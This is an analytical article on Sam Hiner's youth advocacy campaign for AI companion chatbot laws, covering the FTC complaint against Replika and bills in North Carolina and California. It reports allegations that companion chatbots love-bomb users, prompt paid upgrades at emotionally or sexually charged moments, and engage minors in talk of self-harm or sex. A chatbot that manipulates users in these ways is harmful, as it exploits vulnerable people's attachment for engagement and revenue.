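# Sam Hiner's campaign for state laws on AI companion chatbots

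## Sam Hiner, the Young People's Alliance and their case against AI companions

Sam Hiner is the co-founder and executive director of the Young People's Alliance (YPA), an American youth advocacy group. Since January 2025 he and YPA have campaigned for legal limits on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. Much of the campaign has taken place in state legislatures, including those of North Carolina, California and New York.

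Hiner, who comes from Mooresville, North Carolina, was still in high school when he founded YPA with a childhood friend, Mick Tobin, in May 2020. They began by emailing politicians about social media addiction, child marriage, road safety, housing costs and many other issues. According to *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people* (2026), a profile from UNC-Chapel Hill, where Hiner studied economics and sociology, the group grew quickly once he was there and Tobin was at nearby Duke. The profile lists 65 chapters, 1,800 members, five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers. Hiner wants YPA to become "the AARP for young people", a reference to the lobby for older Americans.

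Hiner sought to regulate social media before he turned to chatbots. As students, he and his colleagues spent much of their free time at the North Carolina legislature, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Sam Hiner*, and YPA drafted a state bill on social media algorithms. Hiner told legislators that "manipulative design features" kept young people online when they wanted to leave. The bill died, and so did similar federal legislation. The case against AI companions is largely the same, that the fault lies in the design and that legislatures can regulate it.

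YPA calls itself bipartisan, but Aundrea Gomez argued that it is a vehicle for progressive donors in *The Young People’s Alliance* (2025), an op-ed for AFA Action, the political affiliate of the conservative American Family Association. Gomez pointed to YPA's support for zoning reform and federal oversight of online platforms, to two board members who had founded left-leaning student groups, and above all to its funding. YPA takes grants from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, whose backers include the Omidyar Network and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation.

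InfluenceWatch's *Young People's Alliance* confirms the funding link. It records that in 2023 YPA received an unspecified share of a $2 million funding round, with individual grants of $25,000 to $200,000. That is enough to matter to a small group, but it doesn't show that the donors chose its policies. The partisan label doesn't fit YPA's work on chatbots well, because Republicans sponsored the North Carolina chatbot bills it backed and conservative groups have been among its allies on the issue. YPA's links page lists press coverage of a joint push by youth and family groups for chatbot restrictions. Gomez mentions chatbots only in passing and does not dispute that they do harm. Of the op-ed's objections, the one about privacy also applies to chatbot laws, because a law that specifically protects minors gives companies a reason to find out who is a minor.

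### What an AI companion is, and how it holds a user

Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companions, real risks*, defines AI companions as "persona-driven chatbots" that offer tailored emotional support and "simulate reciprocal relationships". The standard examples are Replika, on the market since 2017, and Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also become companions if users treat them that way. For this reason Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". A bill that defines companions by how companies market their chatbots will therefore miss part of the use.

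Several features keep users attached to AI companions. A companion remembers what the user has told it, so each conversation builds on earlier ones. It also simulates an inner life. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), published in TIME, describes Replika's chatbots as talking about their families and past relationships and keeping a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. Companions also introduce intimacy early. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika's chatbots gave users "presents" and started conversations about confessing love, and users grew attached in as little as two weeks. The app also allegedly offers its paid tier when users are least inclined to refuse. In a report contrasting companions with ordinary chatbots, the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group, wrote that companions "are designed for attachment, not just engagement" (AIBM,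 2025).

The death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, brought these concerns to the attention of legislatures. He died by suicide in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that an unhealthy romantic relationship with the chatbot contributed to his death. Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, had represented asbestos victims and likewise treated the chatbot as a defective product. Character.AI answered that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, according to The Independent's *Chatbots*. The company settled lawsuits from several families in January 2026, which left the question of causation unresolved. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) notes that courts had treated the chatbot as a product and not as protected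 speech.

### The Replika complaint

On 28 January 2025 YPA filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, against Luka, the company that owns Replika. It filed jointly with Encode, a youth group that works on AI policy, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which was already involved in litigation against Character.AI. According to Encode, the complaint relies on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

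Half of the complaint concerns advertising. According to the co-filers' summary, Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, Luka promises therapeutic and emotional benefits that have not been clinically validated and makes unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The ads allegedly misstate scientific research and include testimonials from nonexistent users, with real people's social media handles attached. Replika is nominally for adults, but the filers say some of the ads target teenagers.

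The other half concerns design, and its theory is more ambitious. The filers argue that Luka makes its chatbots as human-like as it can, which deceives users into an attachment that then sells subscriptions. Chow gives two of their examples. When a user taps a blurred "romantic" image sent by a chatbot, an invitation to buy the premium version opens. Chatbots also allegedly bring up the upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. If accurate, these are the most damaging details in the complaint, because it is hard to think of a reason for that timing other than to make the sale.

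"They're love-bombing users," Hiner told Chow, using the term for the flood of early affection a manipulative partner uses to gain a hold on someone. He said the messages come early to get users "hooked". The comparison fits the pattern in the 2023 study. Proving intent would take more evidence, such as company documents or test results showing that Luka tuned the early messages for retention, and an investigation is the usual way to get those.

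The filers asked for an investigation. Replika did not respond to TIME. In 2024, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had responded to earlier criticism by telling the *Washington Post* that no company can account for everything people say in a chat. That response doesn't address the point about upgrade prompts, which the company writes itself.

The complaint's prospects were poor from the start. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in September 2024 that regulators should avoid "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", which came close to rejecting the design theory in advance. Hiner thought the complaint could make progress anyway, and pointed to the Senate's passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill, in 2024. There is no public sign that the complaint led to a case against Luka. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven large AI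 companies, not including Luka, and the effects of their chatbots on young people. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the inquiry.

YPA also sought federal action in other ways. It urged the Food and Drug Administration to classify therapy chatbots as Class II medical devices, which would require them to meet standards of safety and effectiveness. In June 2025 it was one of 22 signatories to Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint about chatbots that pose as therapists. Its signature doesn't show that it wrote any of the text.

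### Hiner's argument, step by step

Hiner and YPA argue that companies build companions to maximise engagement, and that engagement of this intimate kind makes users emotionally dependent. They say this dependence displaces other people, which worsens the loneliness that sent users to the chatbot, and they conclude that the law must change the design. Hiner made most of this case himself in the TIME interview, where he said that the chatbots exist to "manipulate people into spending more time online". TIME presented the call for legislation as the position of groups like YPA.

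**Companies build companions for engagement.** Replika's upgrade prompts are decent evidence for this claim, though they remain allegations. The Stanford report supports the general point less directly. It recommends that industry resist "engagement-maximizing incentives", which implies that they exist. But companions don't all have the same business model. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, averages 50 interactions a day per user by its maker's count, and it also reminds people to contact other humans. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't show that a design is manipulative. The claim is also weaker for general assistants, most of which remind users that they are not human, as Chow noted.

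**Engagement breeds dependence.** Nearly three in four Americans aged 13 to 17 have used AI companions, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025). Gill adds that around half were regular users and that one in five said they spent at least as much time with AI companions as with human friends. The three-in-four figure depends on a broad definition of use. As Robb of Common Sense Media presented the survey, it counted chatting about one's day or getting a different perspective on one's feelings. International surveys that asked about having or using an AI companion have found figures closer to a third. One of these surveys, conducted in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, found that most of those with a companion thought it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global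 study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

None of that is dependence yet. AIBM reports documented cases of dependence, including something like withdrawal when a service shuts down, and says the risk seems to be concentrated among heavy users, who are often isolated and vulnerable. So the step to dependence probably holds for a minority. These surveys can't show how large that minority is, but its size affects whether a law should restrict everyone's chatbot or make companies look for the users in trouble.

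**Dependence displaces people.** This is the crux, and the evidence for it improved a great deal in 2026 without quite reaching Hiner's conclusion.

Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* study of November 2026 looked at friendship, loneliness and AI companionship among people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Век's *Исследование* (2026) gives the sample as 15,925. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Yet around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which would be surprising if chatbots were widely replacing friends. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether "other circumstances" explain the link.

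A study of more than 1,100 Character.AI users also found only correlations, as *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* makes clear. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found worse well-being among people with small social networks who went to the chatbots for emotional support, according to El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026). Zhang called AI companionship a social snack, if not junk food. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) went further and took the study to show that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". But people who already feel bad and have few friends are the ones we would expect to confide in an app.

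An experiment can get around this. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, as the control, one day, with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Relative to the control group, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group and in-person interactions rose by 0.18. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up two weeks after the intervention ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The effects are small, and the researchers found none on emotional state or wider psychological well-being.

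This is the best causal evidence that AI use displaces human contact, but it supports Hiner's case less than it first appears to. The participants were not companion users. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. If displacement happens because people stop asking each other for help, it happens without any love-bombing, and a law against manipulative companions would not prevent it. The effect might well be larger among people who use a chatbot as a partner, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

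AI companions also have benefits. The Stanford report, which came out of a workshop that Anthropic, a chatbot developer, co-organised, lists reduced loneliness, low-stakes practice of social skills, room to explore identity, and support for people who have no other source of it. It treats the net effect as an open empirical question. The uncertainty is even greater for minors. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, describes documented emotional harms in both adults and minors but calls the scientific evidence on minors limited.

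**Hiner concludes that the law must change the design.** Some of the case for regulation doesn't depend on whether chatbots displace friendship. Stanford (2025) reported that Nina Vasan of Stanford Medicine and researchers at Common Sense Media found it easy to draw companions into inappropriate talk about sex, self-harm and violence, and a legislator can act on that finding alone. Companies have also changed designs before any statute required them to. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after the lawsuits. Whether that counts against Hiner depends on whether "the law" includes the threat of damages.

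Deciding which change to require is harder. YPA has backed both a duty of loyalty to users and a ban on human-like chatbots for minors, and the evidence does not favor either. Participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on how much intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster, or when protecting adults becomes paternalistic. The report favors having the device check a user's age once, rather than having every app do it, but acknowledges that no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this at scale.

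## North Carolina: a duty of loyalty for chatbot companies

On 25 March 2025, two months after YPA filed its complaint about Replika, Jim Burgin, a Republican state senator in North Carolina, filed Senate Bill 624 to regulate how companies design almost any commercial chatbot. YPA supported the bill. Its text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2025), has two parts that could have been separate bills. Part I would license chatbots that handle health information. Part II, which contains most of the provisions that matter for AI companions, would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot companies in general.

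### Licences for health chatbots

Under Part I, nobody could operate or distribute a chatbot that "deals substantially with health information" without a licence from the state's Department of Justice. A licensed company would have to prove in peer-reviewed controlled trials that its chatbot works, compare its performance with that of human experts, carry liability insurance, pay for an outside audit every year and report data breaches to the Department within 24 hours. State inspectors could examine the source code, test the chatbot's responses and enter any "factory, warehouse, or establishment" that makes or holds licensed chatbots. This wording seems to come from medical device law, and one clause refers to the chatbots as "such devices". The approach resembles YPA's request to the Food and Drug Administration about therapy chatbots, but this doesn't show that YPA was involved in drafting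 the text.

It is unclear whether Part I would apply to companion chatbots. The bill's definition of health information includes anything relating to a user's mental health, which people often discuss with companions, but the bill doesn't define "substantially". A small developer who did need a licence could hardly afford the trials. The bill sets a $50,000 penalty for breaching the section on inspections but not for breaching the section that forbids operating without a licence, which looks like a drafting mistake.

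### The duty of loyalty and its seven parts

Duties of loyalty come from fiduciary law, which governs relationships where one person has to trust another with their affairs. A lawyer may not profit from a client's secrets, and a trustee may not run a trust for personal gain. Legal scholars, including Jack Balkin of Yale, have argued that companies that gather intimate information about people should owe them a similar duty, as "information fiduciaries". The more familiar duty of care requires reasonable precautions against harm, while a duty of loyalty deals with conflicts of interest. Loyalty suits Hiner's argument well because he complains that companions serve the company's interest in engagement at the user's expense.

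Part II's central rule is that a company may not handle data or design its chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with its users' best interests. Seven subsidiary duties make the rule more specific.

| Subsidiary duty | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Emergencies | Detect and respond to users who say they intend to harm themselves or others, and put their safety ahead of the company's other interests |
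| Emotional dependence | Detect and prevent a user's emotional dependence on the chatbot, and put the user's well-being ahead of engagement |
| Identity | Identify the chatbot as artificial wherever that is not already clear |
| Influence | Avoid steering users towards results that are against their best interests |
| Collection | Collect and keep only the minimum information that a legitimate purpose requires |
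| Personalization | Respect users' best interests when tailoring content to them |
| Gatekeeping | Protect users' interests when governments or other outsiders seek access to them or their data |

Only the duty on emotional dependence is specific to companion-style chatbots. It applies to chatbots designed to create social connections, provide emotional support or companionship, or hold "extended conversation mimicking human interaction". That last phrase could well cover ChatGPT. Whether a chatbot qualifies depends on its "interaction patterns with users" as well as its intended purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the duty just by marketing a companion as an assistant. The other six duties apply to every chatbot whose provider is above a size threshold, including a bank's customer service bot.

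All seven protect both adults and children. The bill does not require age checks or ban minors, whereas a Minnesota bill from the same spring would have banned minors from recreational chatbots. Companies would therefore have much less reason to find out who is a minor, though they would still have some, because the bill treats any information collected from children under 13 as sensitive.

### The notice, the click and the data rules

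The bill would also require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not "human, human-like, or sentient", that it is a program designed to mimic human conversation, that it cannot feel emotions "such as love or lust", and that it has no preferences or feelings of its own. The first two statements are hard to reconcile, since a program that mimics human conversation is human-like in the sense that matters here. The notice must be shorter than 300 words. Users must actively acknowledge it, for example by clicking "I understand", and do so again at the start of each new session, a term the bill does not define.

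The bill's data rules could affect companions more than its drafters perhaps intended. Before storing or analysing data from conversations, a company would have to de-identify it by removing anything that links a specific user to a particular interaction. But companions keep users partly by remembering what those users have said, and a company can't detect dependence without following one person's use over time. The definition of de-identification allows pseudonyms, which may be enough to permit both memory and monitoring. If not, the bill would forbid the monitoring that it requires elsewhere.

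One subsection of the storage rules requires companies to keep all conversations that contain no sensitive personal information for at least 60 days. The next requires every company that meets this standard to use messages that self-destruct after 30 days. Read literally, these rules would require a company to both keep and delete the same conversation.

A third subsection applies the 30-day rule to chatbots used in health care, finance, law, government services, mental health support and education, and to others that mainly process sensitive information. If the rule applies only to these chatbots, most of the conflict goes away, but some remains. When a pupil asks a commercial tutoring chatbot about fractions, the company must keep the conversation for 60 days because it contains nothing sensitive, but must delete it after 30 because the chatbot is used in education. The deletion rule could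 also destroy evidence, so a parent who learned two months later of a child's conversations with a mental health chatbot might have nothing left to show a court.

### One app and one teenager

The bill covers a company if its revenue exceeded $100,000 in any of the last three calendar years, or if it had more than 5,000 monthly US users for at least half of the last twelve months. A companion app that earns $40,000 a year and has 6,000 monthly US users, some of them in North Carolina, would be covered if it had that many users for at least six of those months. The exemption for non-commercial educational and research services wouldn't apply, and because the app offers companionship, it would have all seven duties.

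If each opening of the app starts a new session, the app must display the notice and obtain the click every time. Most teenagers who open the app five times a day would probably stop reading the notice within a day or two.

If the app never shows the notice, the state's attorney general could sue to make it comply and seek damages on behalf of residents. The teenager's family could also sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. At one violation per session, damages for this one user would reach $150,000 in a single month, nearly four times what the app earns in a year.

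Two things could greatly reduce that figure. Only someone who has suffered an "injury in fact" may sue, which in American law generally means a concrete harm, not just a broken rule. So the family would probably have to show that the missing notice harmed the teenager. A court might also treat the missing notice as one continuing violation, which would make the minimum award $1,000. If the teenager had needed $3,000 of therapy as a result, the family would recover the $3,000 instead. The bill doesn't settle how to count violations, and the answer could determine whether a developer of this size stays in the state.

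### Hiner's support and the charge of vagueness

In April 2025, Hiner said he hoped the bill would be "a first step" towards companions that are safe and "aligned with humanity's interests", according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*, which called the bill "even more sweeping" than those in other states. Without such regulation, he said, a generation of children would become "isolated and addicted to these bots". "A generation" is a stretch, given how limited the evidence of dependence is. He also spoke only of children, although the bill would protect everyone.

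Pluribus News describes YPA only as a supporter of Senate Bill 624. In 2023, Chapelboro's *College student group leads NC bill to boost privacy* reported that the group had "put together" House Bill 644, part of its earlier social media campaign. No similar report was found for Senate Bill 624, and the bill's history lists no committee hearing at which Hiner could have testified.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected to the duty of loyalty in May 2025. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* calls the provision vague and "undefined by existing case law", and likens it to the "duty of care" in the Kids Online Safety Act. ITIF worried that companies unsure of what the law required would protect themselves by doing more than it required. They might shut minors out or make companions harder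 for everyone to use, and people would lose a place to explore parts of their personality or find support late at night. ITIF preferred narrower rules, such as limits on gambling-like rewards, clear disclosures, and a role for licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots.

The point about case law is the weaker part of this argument, since any new statutory duty lacks case law until courts apply it, and American courts have long worked with standards as open as "reasonable care". The more important question is whether the text gives a company enough guidance to comply.

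It does for much of Part II. The collection duty requires information to be adequate, relevant and necessary for a legitimate purpose. The duties on emergencies and dependence call for "reasonably effective systems", so a company wouldn't break the law every time its system missed someone. The central rule applies only to significant conflicts. Some cases would also be easy. If Replika's upgrade prompts work as YPA's complaint alleges, the company could tell without a court ruling that they conflict with the user's interests.

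But the bill never defines emotional dependence. Its definition of best interests, "those interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", identifies which interests count but gives no way to judge what serves them. A widower might talk to a companion for two hours every evening and feel better for it. He may be dependent on it or may just enjoy it, and it isn't clear that cutting him off would be loyal. A cautious company would probably limit his use anyway. So ITIF's prediction of overcorrection is most convincing for the one duty written specifically for companions.

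### Refiled, copied and tabled

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Rules and Operations on 26 March 2025, the day after Burgin filed it. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service, lists no action after that.

Burgin tried again on 30 April 2026 with Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2026). The bill kept the seven duties, the size threshold, the damages and the conflict between the two storage rules. Its most useful change was to require the Department of Justice to write rules for both parts by 1 January 2027, whereas the 2025 bill had provided for rules only on licensing. Such rules could define emotional dependence and specify how to count violations, which would partly address ITIF's objection. Unfortunately, the duties would also take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies might have no time to study the rules before having to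 obey them.

Another change, which probably made the bill worse, would require users to click through the notice at the start of each new "interaction" instead of each new "session". The bill defines neither word, but an interaction could be as short as a single message. The new version also extended the notice rules to holders of health licences, who would face the $50,000 penalty for breaking them, and gave the Department $50,000 to publicise the licensing part. On 4 May 2026 the bill moved to the Senate's Appropriations committee, presumably because it now spent money. The North Carolina General Assembly (2026) lists that as the bill's last action.

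The duty of loyalty reached the Senate floor through another bill, House Bill 301, which would bar children under 14 from "addictive" social media and require parental consent at 14 and 15. Chatbots had already come up in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 3 June, when Kelly Stutts, a member of the public, objected to the bill's provisions on AI in schools and cited the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida (Kingdollar, 2026, *North Carolina youth social media ban clears additional hurdle*).

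A week later Sydney Batch, the Senate's Democratic leader, offered a twelve-page amendment, *Amendment House Bill 301* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). It reproduced Burgin's Part II almost word for word and left out the licensing scheme. Batch added a ban on chatbot therapy for minors and a clause letting surviving relatives recover more than $1,000 when a chatbot assisted a suicide. That clause may add little, since the text already allowed actual damages above that sum. Much of the amendment had nothing to do with chatbots. It extended the parental consent rule to 16- and 17-year-olds, required influencers to disclose paid promotions, and raised criminal penalties for AI-generated sexual images of children. YPA's recorded support for Senate Bill 624 dates from fourteen months earlier and doesn't amount to support for this amendment.

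Senator Warren Daniel, a Republican, asked Batch to withdraw the amendment so that a committee could study it as a separate bill, according to Bass (2026), in *NC Senate OKs teen social media ban, Batch pushes to go further*. Batch declined. On 10 June 2026 the Senate tabled the amendment, disposing of it without a vote on its merits. The vote was 28 to 20, with every Republican present voting to table and every Democrat voting against, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #572* (2026).

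Burgin, one of the 28, voted to set aside a duty he had twice proposed himself. His vote is weak evidence of his view of the duty, because the amendment contained much else and because of who was offering it. Bass reported that Republican senators signalled that the chatbot provisions could return as standalone legislation. A standalone bill had already been in the Appropriations committee for five weeks.

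The Senate unanimously passed House Bill 301 itself that same day, which makes some explanations for the failure less likely. The bill sets civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and lets families sue for up to $10,000, so Republicans were evidently willing to restrict addictive products and to let families take companies to court. The bill is narrower than Burgin's, however, because it protects only children, and it defines the platforms it covers partly by how much they are used. *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14* (Kingdollar, 2026) explains that one criterion is whether at least 10% of a platform's users under 16 spend two or more hours a day on it. Hours are a crude measure of addiction, but a company can count them, and the chatbot bills offer no similar measure of dependence. It is impossible to tell from a party-line vote whether that difference swayed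 anyone.

The House unanimously rejected the Senate's changes on 23 June, and both chambers appointed negotiators to a conference committee. The bill history in the UNC School of Government's *Social Media & AI Safety* ends there. Neither chamber's version of House Bill 301 includes the chatbot duty. None of the three proposals has become law. Batch's amendment is dead, and Burgin's two bills remain in committee and will lapse with the 2025–2026 session unless the legislature acts on them.

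## California: the law that passed and the stricter bill that was vetoed

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025. Senate Bill 243, by Democratic senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to give certain notices and to respond when users talk about suicide. Assembly Bill 1064, by Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have allowed minors to use only companion chatbots that met a demanding safety standard. On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Four days later YPA's communications director published an op-ed regretting the decision.

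### What SB 243 requires

The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with some exemptions. It applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT because it defines chatbots by what they can do, not by how they are marketed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) sets out the main duties.

A company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This rule is fairly weak for companion chatbots, because someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend already knows it is artificial, so the company may not have to tell them.

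The law sets further requirements for users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them in every case that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

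The self-harm protocol protects adults too. A company may not let its companion talk to users unless it maintains a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. From 1 July 2027 companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, the same formula as in North Carolina's Senate Bill 624.

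### What the amendments took out

The bill was considerably stronger in July 2025, when it came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs. The committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes that version.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start of each interaction and every three hours | For users who might take it for a human, and for known minors |
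| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Outside audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures, for known minors |
| Reports on suicidal thoughts | Annual | Annual, from July 2027 |
| Exempt products | Customer service chatbots | Also some others, including video game characters and smart speakers |

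The rule on engagement was the closest to Hiner's argument. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines, and the committee's example from chatbots was an unsolicited "I miss you" sent to a user who has gone quiet. Hiner described much the same behaviour in Replika as love-bombing.

Several child-safety groups withdrew their support days before the final votes. In *SB 243 Remove Support*, Haworth (2025) wrote to Padilla on behalf of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California that the amendments would give parents "a false sense of protection". She objected to the weaker notices, the exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting. She also criticised the new requirement of "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, which rewards companies for not finding out. In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) reported that Common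 Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had opposed the bill but ended up supporting it, CalMatters (2025) reported.

Padilla probably didn't need the late amendments to get the bill through his own chamber, since the Senate had passed a stronger version by 28 votes to 5 in June. The final text passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). But he may have needed the amendments to get Governor Newsom's signature. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on them, and Padilla defended them by saying that a bill protects nobody until the governor signs it.

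Megan Garcia, whose son's death Senator Steve Padilla had cited as a reason for the bill, testified for it and welcomed the law. She said in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. Her claim is too strong, because the law requires a protocol and no protocol will catch every message.

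### AB 1064 and the "not foreseeably capable" standard

Under the final text of AB 1064, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, a company could not offer a companion to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these:

- encouraging the child to self-harm, be violent, use drugs or alcohol, or eat in a disordered way
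- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of facts or the child's safety
- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards above

SB 243 mostly regulates a company's conduct, for example whether it took reasonable measures, while AB 1064 would have regulated what the chatbot could foreseeably do. Under AB 1064, a company with excellent filters would still have broken the law if it could foresee that they would sometimes fail, and everyone who builds chatbots knows that filters sometimes fail. The bill didn't specify how unlikely a failure had to be, and most of the argument about it is over that omission. A strict court might have found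 that no existing companion met the standard, while a more lenient one might have read "foreseeably" to mean foreseeable in ordinary use.

However, AB 1064 counted a chatbot as a companion only if it simulated a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore have avoided the bill by switching off the unprompted emotional questions for minors, which is the kind of design change Hiner wants.

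Until 2027, the ban would have applied only to users the company actually knew were children, and after that to anyone the company had not reasonably determined to be an adult. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

Bauer-Kahan had also narrowed her bill. At the end of August it still covered AI systems that give children social scores or assess their emotions, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). It also covered any companion that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". The final list omits attachment, so by mid-September both California bills had lost the provision closest to Hiner's case. North Carolina's duty of loyalty would make companies detect or prevent emotional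 dependence, but neither California bill would have done so.

### A romantic chat that turns to self-harm

Suppose a 15-year-old girl starts talking to a romantic companion chatbot at 8 p.m. At midnight, in the same conversation, she writes that she wants to cut herself.

Under SB 243, the company must refer her to a crisis line, whether or not it knows her age. If it knows she is 15, it must also have told her she was talking to AI and reminded her by eleven o'clock to take a break. The romance is legal and can resume after the referral. Written erotic role-play may be legal too, because the rule on sexual content covers only visual material and direct statements that she should engage in sexual conduct. If she gave a false age and the company believed her, the law requires it to do little more than make the referral.

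AB 1064 would have applied before she opened the app. It would have barred the company from offering her the companion if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage her to cut herself, have an erotic conversation with her or talk her out of telling an adult. It would have allowed a romance that involved none of these. Even if the chatbot responded well that night, the company could still have faced the $25,000 penalty, because the violation was offering her a chatbot that could foreseeably have responded badly. Her parents, though, could have sued only if the violation had harmed her.

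But AB 1064 did not require anyone to refer her to a crisis line. The two bills complemented each other. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan each supported the other's bill and hoped Newsom would sign both.

### Breadth and free speech

TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its allies argued that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. They asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets a user's "social needs". The privacy committee's staff replied that the phrase refers to the human need for belonging, which a mock interview wouldn't normally fulfil, and that the bill deliberately covers general assistants because people do form intense attachments to them. The staff's policy argument is convincing. The definition is still broad, but that does limited harm because the duties SB 243 imposes are light.

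CCIA (2025), asking Newsom to veto AB 1064 on behalf of five business groups, argued that the bill might cover practically all chatbots. Its best example was a chatbot that prompts a child to write in a journal about feelings. Mental health professionals often recommend such journaling, and the prompt looks very much like an unprompted emotional question. Its example of a technical support chatbot was much weaker, because the final text excluded systems designed and marketed solely for technical assistance. CCIA also criticised wording about chatbots "intended to be used" by children that was no longer in the bill.

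Opponents had a good point about the rule against putting validation ahead of facts. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes their example of a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. They also asked whether a chatbot should coldly tell a child the truth about a parent's chances of surviving an illness. Read literally, the bill might well have penalised a kind answer. That is a reason to rewrite or drop this rule, one of six items, but the objection doesn't apply to the items on self-harm and sex.

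The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 on constitutional grounds. It argued that the limits on engagement and the self-harm protocol both regulate the content of speech, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest but thought "protocol" was too vague. It also argued that the warning that companions may not suit some minors was overbroad. That warning is probably safer than EFF suggested. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that courts are more lenient about disclosures that the state requires of businesses. The legislature removed the limits on engagement and kept the protocol.

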